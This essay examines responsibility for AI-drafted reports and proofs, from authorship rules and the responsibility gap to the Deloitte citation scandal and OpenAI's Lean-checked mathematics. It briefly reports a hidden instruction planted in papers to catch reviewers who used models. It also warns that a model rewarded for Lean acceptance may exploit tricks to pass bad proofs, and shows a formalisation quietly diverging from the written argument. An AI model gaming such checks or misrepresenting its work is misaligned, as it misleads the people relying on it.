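Bans on use have other purposes. Many authors don't want anyone to feed their unpublished work to a model, however well the reviewer understands it. A ban is also easier to enforce than a requirement to understand, but only slightly. The organisers admit that a reviewer who knew about the hidden instruction could easily get round it, and that it may have caught only the most careless reviewers.

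Ye's alternative is a set of *ownership checkpoints*. An institution would choose the judgments that matter most, and for each one somebody would have to be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take charge of corrections. In peer review, these might be the assessment of novelty, the main weaknesses and the final recommendation. In a newsroom, they might include a story's factual framing and the interpretation of its sources. Nobody would have to keep every prompt. For the bridge report, a city might ask the engineer to own the judgments about the cables and the next five years, without asking who wrote the site description.

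This directs effort to the right places, but Ye's position paper doesn't test whether checkpoints work. The obvious danger is that they become a formality. All 506 of ICML's reviewers had explicitly promised not to use a model, so a further promise to have understood the paper would probably not have stopped them. A checkpoint would be more convincing if it required an answer that only someone who had read the evidence could easily give, such as which cables the surveyors examined.

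### Depending on what other people know

In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people reasonably believe a great deal on evidence they have never seen and could not assess. A patient trusts her doctor, who trusts the researchers who tested the drug, and those researchers trust one another. Hardwig thought deferring to someone who has the evidence can be more rational than judging for oneself. If he is right, a rule that signers must understand everything they sign would forbid much of modern science.

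Levy applies this kind of argument to authorship. In large medical studies, he says, there is often nobody who understands both the paper's overall contribution and how each component supports it, and nobody who could verify that the whole team collected and analysed the data properly. Some sciences also rely on computer models that have grown over the years in ways no one can now retrace. As an example of a very large team, *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccine modelling with more than 15,000 authors.

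Levy sees three ways to respond. Journals could stop requiring authors to be accountable, but then they might have to accept AI systems as authors. They could enforce the existing criteria and move many researchers into a lesser category he calls "authorship-lite", but much important research would then have no authors. Or they could require each author to answer only for her own contribution. He considers this the smallest change to current practice, and it would still exclude AI.

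Mirończuk builds on the last of these options. He accepts that few people can answer for a whole paper and requires contributors to have warrant only for the claims in their own part. A statistician need not understand the tissue samples, as long as the pathologist does.

This deals with Hardwig's point about colleagues, because someone on the team knows the reasons and a critic can ask for them. It doesn't extend to a part that a model produced. If Mirończuk is right that a model can't hold warrant, nobody has warrant for that part until a human examines and adopts it. A lone author who uses a model may therefore need to understand more of her paper than a member of a large team does.

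Scientists do, however, rely on thermometers and statistical software, which can't hold warrant either. They trust a thermometer because someone has calibrated it. A signer might defend a model's output in the same way, by citing its measured error rate on similar tasks. Mirończuk's test seems to allow this, because an error rate is a reason beyond the output itself. If the engineer tells the councillor that the model reads rust surveys correctly 98% of the time, the councillor has grounds for believing the claim about the cables, but no help in finding out whether this bridge is one of the exceptions. How much understanding a signer needs depends largely on whether that kind of answer is good enough, and it probably isn't for a bridge that people will walk across.

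### Who answers for the whole

Justifying each part of a report separately may also leave gaps between the parts. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, imagines a properly structured historical report in which every citation is genuine and every source supports the sentence attached to it. But nobody has established the report's interpretation, because its central causal claim merely repeats another scholar's conclusion without addressing the counterevidence in the primary documents or explaining why the conclusion fits the present case.

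A defender of local warrant can reply that the step from the parts to the conclusion is itself a claim, so somebody must have warrant for it. That person has to know what each part established, how the results combine and why she trusts the people who produced them, but she need not be able to verify every part. This is much less than the complete grasp that Levy says nobody has, and in most collaborations it is reasonable to ask of a lead author. But it is more than arranging for others to look into complaints, which Levy dismisses as something a research coordinator could do. A coordinator can find the right expert but can't explain why the tissue results and the survival figures together support the treatment.

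When a paper turns out to be fraudulent, though, it may be unfair to blame whoever put the parts together. Helgesson and Eriksson (2017), in *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, argue that it is unreasonable to always hold every author, or one particular author, morally responsible for all of it. They would rather specify who is responsible for which tasks. The Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics at Uppsala University, discussing replies to Levy, says that an author answers for the part she is competent to judge, but that if she suspects something wrong elsewhere, she must speak up and see that someone investigates, unless she can dismiss the suspicion at once.

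The extra duty helps only if somebody becomes suspicious. The missing inspection report on the cracked weld would not make the person who ran the load tests or the person who checked the rust figures suspicious, because it falls in neither person's part. A team that divides its work by claim therefore has to assign someone to look for evidence that isn't covered by any claim. This is easy to forget when a model has assembled the parts, because the draft already includes the connecting argument and no colleague remembers choosing what to leave out.

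### Authors who write nothing

If understanding is what matters, a person could presumably be an author without writing any of the text. Hurshman and colleagues defend this with two cases. Professor Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, a thesis, a rough structure and some citations, and he writes the paper. She criticises the draft, he revises it, and she checks the argument and the references before adding her name as senior author, the person who guides a project and vouches for it. Professor Jones does the same with a language model instead of a postdoc. Smith is an author by the ICMJE's criteria, which accept critical revision in place of drafting. Jones has made the same contribution, so she must be an author too. Otherwise, many senior researchers would not count as authors.

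The argument is about who counts as an author, and Hurshman and colleagues leave open whether anyone should write papers this way. They also limit it to fields whose customs allow someone to be an author without writing the text. That excludes poetry, where the choice of words is a large part of the work, and law, where scholars generally expect everyone named on an article to have written some of it.

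The argument seems sound within the sciences, but it requires a lot of Jones. She can't expect a model to avoid stupid mistakes as reliably as a competent postdoc. Smith can also let Charlie answer for a statistical analysis she doesn't fully follow, but Jones has no one else to answer for the work and may have to vouch for every part herself. Hurshman and colleagues suggest that if Jones does all this, she may be more of an author than Smith. If she only skims the draft, she is not an author at all on their account, because critical review is part of what makes her one.

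An editor can't easily tell these two versions of Jones apart. Schuklenk (2026) argues in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* that editors shouldn't try. He has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years and now hears from authors who submit two or three article-length manuscripts a week. Software for detecting machine-written text is unreliable, he says, and nobody can verify what authors report about themselves. In his view, a journal needs only a guarantor, an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. Reviewers can then judge whether the argument is good.

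Schuklenk's guarantor has to check facts and references, which is more than ICML's offenders appear to have done, but she could still be unable to defend the argument. Mirończuk agrees that a submission form can't reveal whether an author can defend the argument. He expects this to come out later, when a reviewer or a colleague asks why the author chose one method over another. But an author can use a model to answer that question too. Yan and colleagues report that the medical journal *JAMA* forbids authors to draft their responses to reviewers with AI, but this ban is no easier to enforce than the others. Understanding would be harder to fake in a conversation, but editors who are already short of reviewers would have to find people to conduct it.

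## The view that responsibility should follow control

Sometimes a signer can't defend a claim because of other people's decisions. Suppose the city bought a drafting tool that lists the documents it used but not which parts of the archive it searched. A manager then cut the time for each bridge report from two days to an hour. The engineer signs a report omitting the 2023 inspection that found a cracked weld. Under the strict rule, she answers for the omission. If responsibility follows control, she is still partly responsible because she could have refused to sign, but the manager and the tool's designers may be more responsible.

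With machines that learn, some philosophers worry that nobody at all may have had enough control to be responsible.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument for this comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, which he wrote long before anyone drafted reports with language models. His examples include a Mars vehicle that learns which terrain is safe and an office lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The argument runs roughly as follows:

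1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what to expect. She is responsible for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.
3. A learning machine acquires its behaviour from examples or experience, in a form that its makers cannot simply read and correct.
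4. Neither the maker nor the operator can therefore predict or prevent some of the things it does.
5. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for those things, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.

Matthias adds that people won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs, so he expects the gap to widen.

Much of this applies to a finding drafted by AI. The model's developer can't predict what the model will write about a rust survey, and the engineer can't either. If the draft misstates which cables the surveyors examined, neither of them chose that error.

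The fourth step is much weaker for a draft than for a Mars vehicle. Radio signals take 20 minutes to reach Mars, so the vehicle may be in a hole before anyone on Earth can react. A draft does no harm until somebody relies on it, so the engineer can still decide whether to sign it even though she can't control what the model writes.

Matthias considers a similar solution in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, where an expert would verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects the idea because the software is meant for places that have no expert, and says that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. The city does have an expert, but his remark is still relevant because the tool saves little time if the engineer has to search the whole archive again, which gives the city a reason to skimp on checking. The manager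 who allowed only an hour therefore created much of the gap and could close it.

Her control also depends on the error. She has very little control over the omission of a document if the tool's search missed it and she had no time to look for it.

Matthias would not accept a low error rate as a substitute for control. He says that even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help with the question of responsibility. But knowing the error rate does seem to help. An engineer who knows that the model misreads one survey in fifty knows what risk she is taking, and people are often responsible for risks they knowingly took.

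### Whether somebody always has control

Johannes Himmelreich argues that someone does have control over autonomous weapons. A commander may be unable to predict what a weapon will do in each situation but still decides whether to deploy it. In Himmelreich's view, being in command can be enough for moral responsibility. By the same reasoning, the city official who approved the drafting tool would share responsibility for its errors.

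This reply works better for a pattern of errors than for a single mistake. If the official tested the tool fairly, gave engineers enough time and still got one bad report in a thousand, it is hard to see what she did wrong. But she may owe people an explanation and a correction. Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap partly because he thinks people can be held responsible in several ways, so when blame is unwarranted, some other response is usually still appropriate.

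Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance. He worries that such cases will become common. For drafted findings, the responsibility gap would be the errors that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. Most of the fabricated citations in court filings fall outside it, because the lawyers could easily have caught them.

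Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps, with different causes and different remedies. In a *culpability gap*, nobody can fairly be blamed. In a *moral accountability gap*, nobody can explain to the people affected why something happened, so what is missing is close to what Shoemaker calls answerability. In a *public accountability gap*, officials can't give citizens such an explanation. An *active responsibility gap* arises earlier, when the people who build or run a system don't regard preventing harm as their job.

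Their distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap may do nothing for the others. Insurance could pay for repairs to the footbridge, but a councillor still wouldn't know why anyone thought the cables were sound. Giving the engineer more time might prevent the next error without compensating anyone for this one.

### Blaming the computer and blaming the operator

Even when somebody did have control, it can be hard to make that person answer. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computerised societies, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) later revisited in a paper she co-wrote:

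- *Many hands*: so many people contributed to the result that it is hard to assign responsibility to any of them.
- *Bugs*: developers treat errors as an unavoidable part of software, and therefore as nobody's fault.
- *The computer as scapegoat*: people blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
- *Ownership without liability*: companies own software and profit from it but disclaim responsibility for what it does.

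Knowing about a fault is normally a reason to guard against it. An engineer who knows that a gauge sticks should take a second reading. Language models are well known to invent sources sometimes, which makes the excuse about bugs especially tempting, but it is also a reason to check the sources.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes almost the reverse of using the computer as a scapegoat. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation that runs it.

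One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup water couldn't get through because somebody had left another valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position.

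The operators had no direct reading of the water level. They had to infer it from a tank that stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted.

Newspapers blamed "human error". The presidential commission on the accident recognised systemic problems but still wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects to concentrating on them because managers had known about the faulty pipe for weeks and had told workers to cut corners in testing, and the designers had provided misleading instruments.

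A drafting tool that shows a tidy list of sources but not what its search missed could mislead an engineer in a similar way. But she is usually in a better position than the operators, who had to interpret several alarms at once in the early morning. She can postpone signing and go to the archive. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* had months and repeated warnings from a judge, so calling him a moral crumple zone would excuse him for something he controlled. The term would fit much better for a junior official who had to approve thirty drafts a day and risked her job by slowing down.

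### Credit and blame

In 2023 Sebastian Porsdam Mann and others argued that people who use generative AI can't take full credit for good results but can still deserve blame for harmful or careless use.

This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because credit generally depends on skill or effort, while carelessness is enough for blame. When the engineer signs an analysis she barely read, she has achieved very little if it is excellent but has been negligent if it is terrible.

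The asymmetry looks less fair given who benefits. If the tool lets the engineer sign five reports a week instead of two, the city saves money and the vendor collects a fee, but she can be blamed for errors in more than twice as many reports. Those who set the pace and profit from it should then share the blame for errors that the pace made likely. The city could also give her credit for checking, since she otherwise gets nothing for spending an afternoon finding the report on the cracked weld.

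### Who could have prevented what

Control over a drafted finding usually lies with several parties, and their present duties don't always match what they could have prevented:

| Party | What it could have prevented | What duties it has now |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | False citations and some bad inferences, by reading the sources | Professional and court rules; duties to the employer |
| Employer | Rushed reviews and uncontrolled use of AI tools | Its contract with the client; usually, liability for employees' negligence at work |
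| Commissioning client | Reliance on a report that nobody had checked | Its own duties to the people affected, if it is a public body |
| Tool vendor | References that lead nowhere; displays that hide gaps in a search | Whatever its contract promises, which may be little |
| Model developer | Some invented sources, through better training and testing | Its contracts, plus general law that courts have only begun to apply to false output |

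Vendors and developers often use their terms to pass the risk to the user. OpenAI's December 2024 terms required individual users to check output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous year. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because OpenAI had warned users that the system made mistakes.

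Such terms have some justification for a company that sells a general chatbot, because the customer knows whether they are drafting a birthday speech or a bridge report and the company doesn't. This reason is weaker for a company that sells a tool specifically for legal research or engineering. That company could link every reference to a real document once, for all its customers, but the usual terms leave each customer to catch fake references separately.

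Contract terms may settle who pays, but they don't change what the vendor could have prevented. The pedestrians on the footbridge also never agreed to them.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. After the department published the 237-page report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in it. According to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, the first error he noticed was a nonexistent book attributed to a law professor at his university. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal judge,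 which Rudge thought was more serious because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

In a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte explained how the errors arose. The employment department had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. At the end of the project, staff also used ChatGPT and Deloitte's in-house system, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Everyone on the team had received training that stressed checking output against the sources. Deloitte wrote that the team reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

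Deloitte added that it had told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary there, disputed this in a letter that the department released. Deloitte staff had apologised for poorly transcribed citations, she wrote, but had never told the department that AI was the cause. Deloitte had also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Rishniw demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, because the contract made that payment depend on a report of professional quality. Deloitte repaid it.

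When Deloitte sent the department the corrected report on 26 September, it said that the methodology sections now recorded the tool for analysing code. Its letter did not mention MyAssist or the use of AI on citations. Deloitte therefore disclosed the use that its client had approved, although it had blamed a different use for the errors. A reader could easily conclude that the approved tool had invented the references.

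Fortune (2025) quotes Deloitte's assurance that the changes "in no way impact or affect" the findings and recommendations. Rudge doubted the claims that had rested on fake sources because the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had no particular source (Hindustan Times, *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*). That is a good reason to doubt those claims, but not necessarily the findings that came from analysing the code. The department kept the recommendations and replaced the report with another corrected version in February 2026 (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

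On the control view, the staff who used AI on the citations and the colleagues who reviewed them share the responsibility, since either group could have looked up the sources. Deloitte could have allowed AI to format references but not complete them, or had someone outside the team check them. It had built one of the tools, MyAssist, on OpenAI's models, so it was both the staff's employer and the tool's vendor. The department could have asked about every use of AI and checked a sample of references before publication. In the correspondence that the two departments released, nobody raised OpenAI's part.

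In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised in a letter from its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, who took responsibility for the failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". By December, the partner in charge was leaving (*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*, 2025). The department's secretary believed Deloitte had disciplined staff but did not know how many. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, objected that "removing one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture.

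The partner may well have deserved to go, since partners are supposed to control how their teams work. But Pocock's objection became stronger in 2026, when errors blamed on AI were found in a Deloitte report on merging three universities in Western Australia. Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* reports that the state suspended the firm from most of its government work for three months and demanded a full refund of the A$166,000 fee. If similar errors recur in different projects, the obvious place to look for the cause is the firm.

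### When a firm has a policy

American courts have sometimes spared law firms that had rules on AI. In a 2026 case over AI errors, a firm with a policy and training was not penalised, but the lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee had to pay $2,500. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* describes another firm that was spared, after an associate pasted parts of a brief into Microsoft Copilot to improve the writing and did not realise that it had added cases. That firm's policy prohibited generative AI unless its AI committee had approved the product.

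There is a good argument for this leniency. A firm can't watch everything its lawyers type, and a lawyer who breaks a clear rule takes away some of the firm's control. The subcommittee's chair also had more influence than most lawyers over how the firm used AI, which makes the chair a poor candidate for a moral crumple zone. But if having a policy is enough to protect a firm, the firm can escape responsibility very easily. A better test is whether anything the firm did would probably have stopped the error.

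According to Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, a firm of roughly 440 lawyers once required approval from its leadership and IT department before lawyers used AI in briefs. Its later policy required only that lawyers review the output meticulously. The firm had removed a check by other people and left the checking to whoever was drafting. The lawyer in question had published on the dangers of unverified AI, so more training would probably not have helped, but having someone else look up the cases might have.

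Other judges have held supervisors or firms responsible. *US Judge Rules Senior Lawyers Liable for AI-related Errors by Junior Staff* (The Law Reporters, 2026) describes a penalty for a managing partner over a junior lawyer's brief. *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) reports sanctions of $10,500 against a New York lawyer and his firm.

Deloitte, too, had a policy and had trained everyone on the team, but it still had to repay part of its fee. The outcomes differed largely because the judges were deciding whom to punish for misleading a court, while the department had paid a firm for a sound report and did not get one. The department did not need to find out which employee had used MyAssist before asking for its money back.

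### Whether anyone still has to answer

Responsibility doesn't have to shrink as more people share it, even though each of five responsible parties can blame the other four. If an engineer and her manager could each have stopped a bad report, both may be fully to blame, although their shares of any payment for the damage must add up to 100%.

A single party, usually the signer or her employer, could answer to everyone who relied on the finding, then recover costs from the others, such as the software supplier, according to what each controlled. The public would still know whom to ask, which is the main advantage of the strict signature rule, but nobody would have to assume that the signer caused the problem.

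But this arrangement depends on bargaining power. A small engineering firm that pays for a collapsed footbridge can recover almost nothing from an AI developer whose terms cap its liability at $100. Deloitte is in a stronger position, and a footer on Gorton's apology limited the firm's liability under Australian professional standards law.

Payment also doesn't explain what went wrong. In September Deloitte wrote that its staff had followed their training and the firm's policies when reviewing the AI output. Six weeks later, Gorton wrote that the firm had not followed appropriate review processes. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither identifies who checked the citations or which ones they opened.

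## The view that a machine-checked claim needs no human who understands it

In mathematics, it can matter much less who checked an argument, because a program can check every step, and anyone who doubts the result can run the program again. On the most permissive view of AI-drafted findings, nobody needs to understand why a claim is true once it has passed such a check. Mathematicians had to take this view seriously in 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written proofs, some with machine checks and some without.

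### Trusting a reliable process

Scientists' trust in a calibrated thermometer fits reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Under this theory, the believer doesn't have to understand the process.

In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended this theory to computer simulations under the name *computational reliabilism*. A simulation of the atmosphere takes far more steps than anyone could follow. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can still be justified in believing its output if they have good grounds for thinking it reliable. These include tests of the code against known solutions and real measurements, results that stay much the same when the assumptions change, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgment of experts in the subject.

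A program that checks proofs is dependable because it applies a small set of fixed rules, many people have tested it, and independent programs can check the same proof again. Human referees are less dependable. When Thomas Hales submitted a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, the referees worked on it for years and were still only 99% certain it was correct. A publisher who relies on a good proof checker may be taking less risk than a journal that relies on referees.

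But reliabilism is a theory about what people may believe, and a signer also has to answer for what she publishes. The view therefore needs the further premise that a signer owes her readers only good grounds for believing a claim. This is plausible if the reader is a programmer who only needs to know that an algorithm will always finish in time, but less plausible if the reader wants to know why the algorithm is fast so that she can design a better one.

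### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that the smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then ran for more than a thousand hours to confirm that none of them could occur in such a counterexample, which was more checking than anyone could do by hand.

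The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko didn't doubt the four-colour theorem, but he objected in 1979 that its computer-assisted proof changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A mathematician can go through a traditional proof and see that the conclusion must be true, whereas people believe the four-colour theorem partly because they trust that a machine worked properly, which is more like trusting an experiment. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians so impressed by a genius called Simon that they accepted "Simon says" as a step in a proof, and asked how trusting a computer was any different.

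One difference is that people can inspect a program and run it again. Mathematicians also already take a lot on trust, since few have checked every theorem they cite. In the 2000s, Georges Gonthier rewrote the whole proof, including the computer's part, as code that a proof-checking program could verify. That dealt with worries about bugs in the original programs, but a machine still did the checking, so it wasn't the kind of proof Tymoczko wanted.

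The precedent also supports less than it may seem to, because Appel and Haken understood why checking those arrangements would settle the question, and other mathematicians could follow that part of the argument. The *Annals of Mathematics*, which printed Hales's proof, makes a similar division in its rules. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the journal considers computer-assisted proofs only for exceptionally important theorems. Referees must check the human part in the traditional way, and an interested person must be able to confirm easily that the code does essentially what the authors claim. A model can now write both parts, possibly without anyone understanding either.

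### What a Lean check establishes

Most of the machine checks in the 2026 dispute used Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical arguments written as code). *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains how it works. A person or a model types a statement and a series of commands for proving it. Lean turns the commands into a single program called the proof term, and a small trusted component, the kernel, checks that the term proves the statement.

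If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, the definitions it uses and any assumptions written into it. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof but still has to read the statement, because, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out, the kernel doesn't check whether the statement matches the intended claim. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, which is true only because there are no such primes. A model that translates a hard conjecture into Lean could make it easy to prove in the same way, by adding an assumption that nothing satisfies.

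Readers should also confirm that the file contains no extra axioms and no use of "sorry", the keyword that marks a gap in a Lean proof. The kernel can also have bugs. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) report in *The Industrialization of Noise* that in the summer of 2026 the kernel accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. They add that Nanoda, an independent checker, missed the errors too.

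DeMillo and Lipton, computer scientists and long-standing critics of formal verification, think bugs in the kernel of a proof checker such as Lean undermine the whole approach. That seems too strong. Once developers fix a bug, they can run every old proof through the corrected kernel, while a journal has no comparable way to recheck the papers its referees approved. But bugs matter more when a model writes the proofs. If developers reward a model whenever Lean accepts its work, they also reward any trick that gets a bad proof accepted.

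### OpenAI takes responsibility for correctness

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. The results included new limits on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. Staff prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI said that it took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, but that its system had generated the arguments. It did not want to claim human authorship because that would misrepresent how the proofs were produced.

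This is honest about who did what, and it gives readers somewhere to send a correction. But correctness is only part of what authors normally answer for. Experts told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016. OpenAI had also announced that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, and later changed the wording. Lean can't detect a missing citation because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

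On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems or groups of related results. It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and kept the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in an article carried by ACS (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have formalised 300 of the main results. That would be about 42% if each manuscript has one main result, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the same percentage, citing the repository. DeMillo and Lipton count only 162 machine-verified papers, and it isn't clear why the counts differ. By either count, most of the manuscripts had no machine check of their main result.

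A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction used in two related papers. OpenAI revised another 14, repairing proofs, correcting claims and stating assumptions more clearly. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

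Townsend's advice seems right. A faithful formalisation would have exposed a sign error that broke the argument, so the withdrawals support machine-checking proofs before publishing them. OpenAI knew the risk, having written in February in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of a set of research-level proofs was hard to establish without expert review. In October, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification and would withdraw any it couldn't fix (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the remark to Retraction Watch).

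Correcting mistakes within a day is a form of accountability, and many human authors are much slower. But someone has to find the mistakes first. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty of the manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of them had a formal verification. The permissive view doesn't excuse OpenAI from understanding the unverified proofs, because it applies only to claims that a machine has checked.

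### One theorem and possibly two proofs

OpenAI's best-known result of the year had a complete Lean proof. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said that a solution can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time. Its model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

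Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written paper with the Lean code. They start with a much simpler case. Let

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$$

and suppose someone wants to prove that $p(x)\geq 0$ whenever $x\geq -1$. Their deliberately bad proof factorises $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, and $x-1$ is negative whenever $x$ is less than 1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted it, but the original argument was still wrong.

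Something similar happened with Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper. The lemma concerns a smooth function $F$ on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined, and the average value of $F$ is zero. The operator $N$ takes a function's rate of change in one fixed direction. $N^{-1}F$ is therefore the zero-average function whose rate of change in that direction is $F$. The norm $\|F\|_{C^r}$ is the largest size that $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches. The paper claims

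$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\leq C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}},$$

but the closest result in the Lean code amounts to

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\leq K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

Here $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants that don't depend on $F$. When $m=0$, the paper's estimate bounds $N^{-1}F$ using only bounds on $F$ and its first four derivatives. The Lean version also requires a bound on the fifth derivatives. If those are enormous and the others are small, the paper's estimate is useful but the Lean estimate is nearly worthless. The paper's estimate implies the Lean one, because including more derivatives can only make the right-hand side larger. The reverse doesn't hold, so the Lean check doesn't certify the lemma as written.

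The two versions differ because they use different arguments. Both break $F$ into waves of frequency $k$, and undoing $N$ can multiply the size of a wave by up to a constant times $1+|k|$. With four extra derivatives, the remaining terms shrink like $(1+|k|)^{-3}$, which is enough because in two dimensions any power above the second gives a finite total. The Lean code relies on a general result that uses a fourth power, which requires one more derivative. A reader who knows some Fourier analysis can follow the paper's version in a few lines, and it looks right, but if she accepts it that way, the lemma is supported by her own reading rather than by the Lean check.

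Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the lemma is false or that the paper's proof fails. They found the same mismatch between four and five derivatives elsewhere in the code. They also found that the paper and the code differ in both the formula and the argument for a later estimate on fluid pressure. When they told ChatGPT they were worried about Lemma 8.6, it identified the discrepancy in under four minutes. Because they had pointed it to the right place, this doesn't show that a model would find such problems unaided, but it suggests that comparing each lemma with its code need not take long.

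They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, as a faithful translation must, is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem). No program can therefore translate every possible text correctly. The proof is much weaker evidence about how often a careful translator, human or machine, gets an ordinary paper wrong, so the examples from OpenAI's code are the more worrying part of their case.

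OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. If both are right, the theorem is proved and the permissive view has passed its hardest test so far. But the paper contains many other claims that mathematicians may want to use. Someone who cites Lemma 8.6 because it needs only four extra derivatives is relying on a claim that this code doesn't prove. For that lemma, the Lean code is like the 2019 survey in the bridge report, a real source that doesn't support the claim attached to it.

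### A proof that its examiners don't fully understand

On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians have never shown that it has a sound mathematical foundation. The announcement, which *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes, dates the written proof to 9 September. Because the work was so long and complex, OpenAI waited until it had finished the Lean version on 16 October before giving the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists. They kept it private because they wanted to be convinced that it was correct.

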